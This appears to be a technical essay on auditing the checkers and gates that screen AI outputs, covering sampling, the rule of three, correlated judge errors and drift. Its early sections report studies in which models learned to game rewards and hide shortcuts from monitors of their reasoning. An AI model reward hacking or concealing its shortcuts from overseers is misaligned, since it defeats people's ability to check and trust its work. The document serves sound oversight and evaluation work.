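*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record alone cannot show whether a checker is passing flawed outputs. The checker gives a flawed output that passes the same reward as a sound one, so the record would look the same if every passing output were sound. More verdicts from the same checker don't help. The paper proposes auditing some of the passing outputs to find out which are correct, then using those labels to adjust the training. In a test with a language model, correctness had been falling while the pass rate rose, and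 the adjustment reversed the fall.

Training only on the outputs that pass has a similar weakness. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that drawing many samples per problem gives rare false passes more chances to enter the training data.

Penalising a model whenever a checker raises an alarm can fail too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models trained this way consistently learned to game the task and avoid detection. Less accurate simulated checkers whose errors followed no pattern worked better, presumably because the model had no consistent weakness to exploit. A low number of alarms therefore doesn't prove that the training worked. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports readings near zero both in training runs with little gaming and in runs that consisted almost entirely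 of gaming.

Google found a case of this kind in its own training. Its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a run in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

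These figures measure different things. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease.

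The case is limited evidence. The run was small, Google did not use it for any product, and *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on such training as inconsistent. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that rewarding a model partly on a check of its reasoning made it more capable and better behaved, as long as the training pressure was light.

It also applies only partly to output gates. A gate whose verdicts are never fed back into training doesn't change the model, so it can't cause the model to hide anything. Google's run also applied training pressure to the reasoning, whereas most gates check the finished output. Training a model to write code that passes tests is common, and the risk is that the remaining flaws will be ones the tests can't detect.

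The case applies most directly when a gate checks the model's reasoning for signs of trouble and the company then trains the model on those verdicts. According to the safety report, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids using its monitors' outputs as a training signal and instead uses them to find and fix faults in its training tasks. A company with a gate can likewise use the verdicts to fix unclear prompts, missing documentation and weak tests.

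Engineers can create a milder version of the problem without training a model. If they rewrite a prompt 50 times and keep the version with the highest pass rate, they may have chosen the one whose faulty outputs are most likely to pass the checker. A separate checker that isn't used for training or prompt selection can guard against this, as long as it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

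## Measuring how many flaws still get through

A gate's own records can't show how many flaws it misses, because a false pass looks the same in them as a correct one. People have to judge some of the outputs independently, both before the gate controls anything and for as long as it runs.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the gate runs on live requests and records a verdict on each output, but the verdicts don't affect what is shown or run. Human judges label the same outputs without seeing the verdicts, so the gate can't influence their labels. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls this shadow mode and notes that it captures the real mix of cases, which older data may not.

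*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at a Toronto children's hospital of a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. On test images from the original data, the model scored an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one 90% of the time. Researchers then recorded its predictions for new patients, whose doctors treated them as usual without seeing the predictions. On these new cases, it scored the obstructed kidney higher 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

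At the chosen threshold, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, so it caught 100% of the obstructions. Reporting only the catch rate would have made the model look perfect.

The new patients were younger, and the team first adjusted the model for age and for which kidney was affected. This barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images raised the figure to about 85%, and a retrained model reached about 91% in a second silent trial. The threshold was still off. The team had aimed to catch 90% of obstructions, but the model caught 97% and wrongly flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys.

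A silent trial can also measure how long checks take and how often they fail. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends deciding beforehand who will review unusable inputs and uncertain results. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals run silent trials in very different ways. Because there is no standard procedure to copy, a designer should write down the sample size, the definition of a flaw and the pass mark before the trial starts.

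### Auditing released and blocked outputs

In the next stage the gate acts on its verdicts, but a person still checks every output it releases before anyone uses it. This stage can reveal effects that a silent trial can't, such as users rewording a request after a block. Once the results support the limit, people can check random samples instead.

The samples must include blocked outputs, which Expedia's later audits of HALLELUAI left out. The gate in the first section's example releases 8,750 of every 10,000 outputs, and 2.3% of those released are flawed. Suppose an update makes its checker stricter, raising the share of flawed outputs it catches from 80% to 90% and the share of sound outputs it blocks from 5% to 40%. The flawed share of released outputs falls to 1.8%, so an audit of those outputs alone would show an improvement, even though the gate now blocks 3,600 sound outputs instead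 of 450.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often misjudge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make them more critical of such code.

Suppose auditors draw 400 released and 400 blocked outputs at random from the original gate's 10,000:

| | Outputs | Found in the sample of 400 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 8,750 | 9 flawed | 197 false passes |
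| Blocked | 1,250 | 144 sound | 450 false blocks |

The gate therefore blocked about 800 flawed outputs and released about 197, a catch rate of 80%. One sample alone would not be enough to calculate this rate. The estimate is rough because finding nine flawed outputs in a sample of 400 is consistent with a flawed share of 1% to 4.2%, and therefore with a catch rate of 68% to 90%.

To avoid automation bias, the auditors should receive both samples mixed together, without the gate's verdicts. They can test blocked machine commands in a simulator to find out whether they were safe without running them on the real machine.

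### When human judges disagree

An audit can't measure a flaw rate much lower than the auditors' error rate. Suppose auditors miss 20% of flaws and wrongly flag 2% of sound outputs. If 0.1% of released outputs are flawed, the auditors will flag about 2.1%. If 0.5% are flawed, they will flag about 2.4%. In both cases, most of the flagged outputs are sound, so someone has to re-examine each one before counting it as flawed.

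Two people can estimate how many flaws the auditors missed by judging the same sample separately, since re-examining flagged outputs doesn't find those flaws. If one person finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 18 are the same, then the second person has found 60% of the first person's flaws. If the second person also found about 60% of all the flaws, their 24 imply a total of about 40. Together the two found 36, so they both missed about four. The real number missed is probably higher, because flaws that are hard for one person to see tend to be hard for the other.

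Sometimes there is no right answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used sets of short reasoning questions, each answered by 100 people. On some questions with three possible answers, people split almost evenly among them. Suppose three auditors judge 1,000 outputs, all three call 12 of them flawed, at least two call 20 flawed, and at least one calls 45 flawed. The flaw rate is then 1.2%, 2% or 4.5%, depending on how many auditors must call an output flawed for it to count. A larger sample wouldn't settle which rate is right, though a clearer definition of a flaw might. Until there is one, an honest report gives the whole range, from 1.2% to 4.5%.

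### How many clean outputs are enough

A sample can contain no flaws even when some outputs are flawed. If a proportion *p* of outputs is flawed, the chance that *n* random outputs are all flawless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* flawless outputs the 95% upper bound on the flaw rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley. For example, a surgeon who has done 30 operations without a particular complication can say only that its rate is probably below 10%.

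To support a limit of 0.1%, the auditors need 3,000 clean outputs. Each flaw they find raises the number:

| Flaws found | Outputs needed to support a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The team should choose the sample size in advance. If it discards the results after each flaw and starts again, even a bad gate will eventually produce a sample with no flaws.

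A gate also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true flaw rate were 0.05%, half the limit, only 22% of 3,000-item samples would contain no flaws. For a 90% chance of a flawless sample, the rate would have to be about one in 28,000.

The rule assumes that the sample resembles live use, so each severity class and each important kind of request needs its own count.

### Failure rates too low to test

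The same rule applies to hours of operation. The boundary between the two strictest bands of IEC 61508 is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. To show with 95% confidence that a system's rate is no higher than that, it would have to run for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without a dangerous failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need more than three years, and nobody could change the software in that time.

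*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why better statistics don't solve this problem. It considers whether engineers could rely on a program's record of improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

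Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it only even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after such a test must already have had strong reasons to believe the program was that reliable.

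Engineers had hoped to get around the problem by having separate teams write versions of a program that vote on each result. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more fail in the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of failure could be as high as 1% an hour.

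Separate teams make some of the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Testing also can't establish independence when joint failures are very rare. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failures.

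Faster computers have been of limited help. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulations can now run very long tests, but the main doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and the program that marks the results is correct.

Designers instead try not to rely on complex software having such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in simple, separate subsystems and keeping safety monitors as independent of the main controls as possible. They cite British nuclear guidance that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed.

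In the earlier tank example, the float switch backs up the gate. Suppose tests show that at most one dangerous command gets past the gate in 10,000 hours. Showing this takes 30,000 hours of operation with no dangerous command getting past, which 100 plants could collect in under two weeks. If the switch fails once in 10,000 demands and the two failures are unrelated, dangerous commands get past both at a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ an hour. The designer then has to look for causes that could make both fail, such as the same wrong figure for the safe water level in each.

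Formal proof is the other main option, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini regretted that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. They also disagreed with experts who refuse to assign any probability to design faults, arguing that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Joint failures also matter when designers add a second checker to a gate. Suppose each checker misses 10% of flaws. If their errors are independent, only 1% of flaws get past both. If the second misses 60% of the flaws the first missed, 6% get past both.

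The second checker also adds false blocks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed and each checker blocks 5% of sound outputs. The first checker misses 10 flaws. With independent errors, the second stops nine of them and blocks about 43 more sound outputs, which is worthwhile if a false pass is at least five times as bad as a false block. If it stops only four, a false pass has to be about 11 times as bad. (The checkers may share false blocks too, in which case the second one costs less.)

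The 60% figure is realistic for language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but pairs of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With error rates near 8%, when one model was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60% of the time. On average, frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with each other, so using different companies' models didn't help much.

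Under a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r* carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built on smaller open models, so those ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation among the three frontier models was 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4.

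Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families and found that together they were only about as useful as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the main set, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors would never make the group more useful than 2.6 independent judges.

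A majority vote can therefore do worse than one good model. The first three rows come from Kohli and the last from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026):

| Test | Models | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
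| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Comparing voting with the best single model is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers have been scored. Still, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the legal questions, and voting missed many of those correct answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

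Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses, and more accurate models agreed on errors more often.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged cases where a different kind of checker had been confident but wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible explanation in the paper is that the written criteria clearly supported one answer and the human label gave another.

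Adding a second model can still catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude found 56 in a fresh session, GPT-5.4 found 64, and together they found 85. Two Claude reviews together found only 64, but two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair missed 65 errors, when 54 would be expected if the two models' misses were independent. The study was small, and a program rather than a person decided which errors each review had found.

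Extra checks help most when the first checks disagree. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of seven judges with a separate verification signal changed no decisions when at least five judges agreed, but raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points on 4–3 votes. A gate could run its slowest check only on close votes. Only random audits would then catch errors that all the judges agree on, so the audits can't be limited to close votes.

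The designer can measure how often two checkers miss the same flaws by running both on outputs that people have already judged flawed. If the first checker misses 100 outputs and the second misses 60 of those, the overlap is 60%, give or take ten percentage points. Getting 100 misses takes 1,000 flawed outputs if the first checker misses 10% of them. The designer can plant flaws to reach that number, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

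### Judges that favour their own output

A judging model may be especially lenient towards its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this using requirements that a program could check, including tests of code. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. Such a judge that wrongly passes 10% of other models' failures would wrongly pass more than 15% of its own. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

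Hiding which model wrote an answer isn't enough to stop a judge model from favouring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of the effect. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family. The likely cause is a preference for familiar kinds of answer, which remains when the names are hidden.

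*UDA* (2025) reports that the bias ranged from −38% to +90% on one test, so some models underrate their own answers. A designer therefore has to measure the bias for the particular generator and judge.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models missed incorrect code and risky actions more often when they judged them in the conversation that had produced them than in a new one. Song found only a small difference, which could have been chance, but starting a new conversation takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway. Khullar and colleagues also warn that developers often test a judge on stored examples from elsewhere, which makes it look more reliable than it will be on its own output. The silent trial should therefore use the same setup as the live system.

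### Drift and recalibration

If the generator or the kinds of request change, a gate that passed all these tests can get worse, and its conformal guarantees can stop holding. The same can happen if the checker changes, for example when a provider updates a hosted model.

The share of outputs that the gate blocks is the easiest warning sign to track, but it is ambiguous. The gate in the example normally blocks 12.5% of outputs. If this falls to 8.75%, the generator may have halved its flaws, which would lower the flawed share of passed outputs to 1.1%. Or the checker's catch rate may have fallen from 80% to 42.5%, which would raise that share to 6.3%.

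Testing the checker on a stored set of flawed outputs can distinguish between the two explanations. If it examines the same 200 every week, it should catch about 160, and a fall to 85 would mean that the checker has changed. Stored examples can't reveal new kinds of flaw, so random audits are still needed.

Small audits take time to detect a change in the share of flawed outputs. Auditors who check 100 released outputs a week would normally find about nine flaws in four weeks. An alarm set at 16 flaws would go off by chance in about 3% of four-week periods and would catch a doubling of the flawed share about three times in four.

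Some people also probe a gate by varying a request until something passes. If the gate stops 99% of their attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one flawed output through. Random audits will rarely include these cases, so the service should count blocked attempts per account, slow down repeated ones and have a person review unusual patterns. Explaining in detail why an output was blocked helps honest users fix it but also helps people who are probing the gate.

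The team should agree on its triggers before anything goes wrong:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New version of the generator, checker or prompts | Run a silent trial while the old version stays in use |
| New file format, software library or sensor | Rerun stored examples, then run a short silent trial |
| New kind of request | Review every output of that kind until it has its own calibration set |
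| Block rate or scores outside their usual range | Audit extra released and blocked outputs the same day |
| Fewer stored flaws caught, or an audit estimate above the limit | Return to full review and find the cause |
| One critical flaw released | Stop that kind of output until someone finds the cause |

There is little evidence about which triggers work best. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found few direct studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

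Recalibration means choosing a new threshold from recently judged outputs, which works only if the scores still rank outputs well. The kidney model's team, for example, had to fix the images first. After a repair or a new version, the count of clean outputs should restart from zero, because the earlier 3,000 came from a different system.
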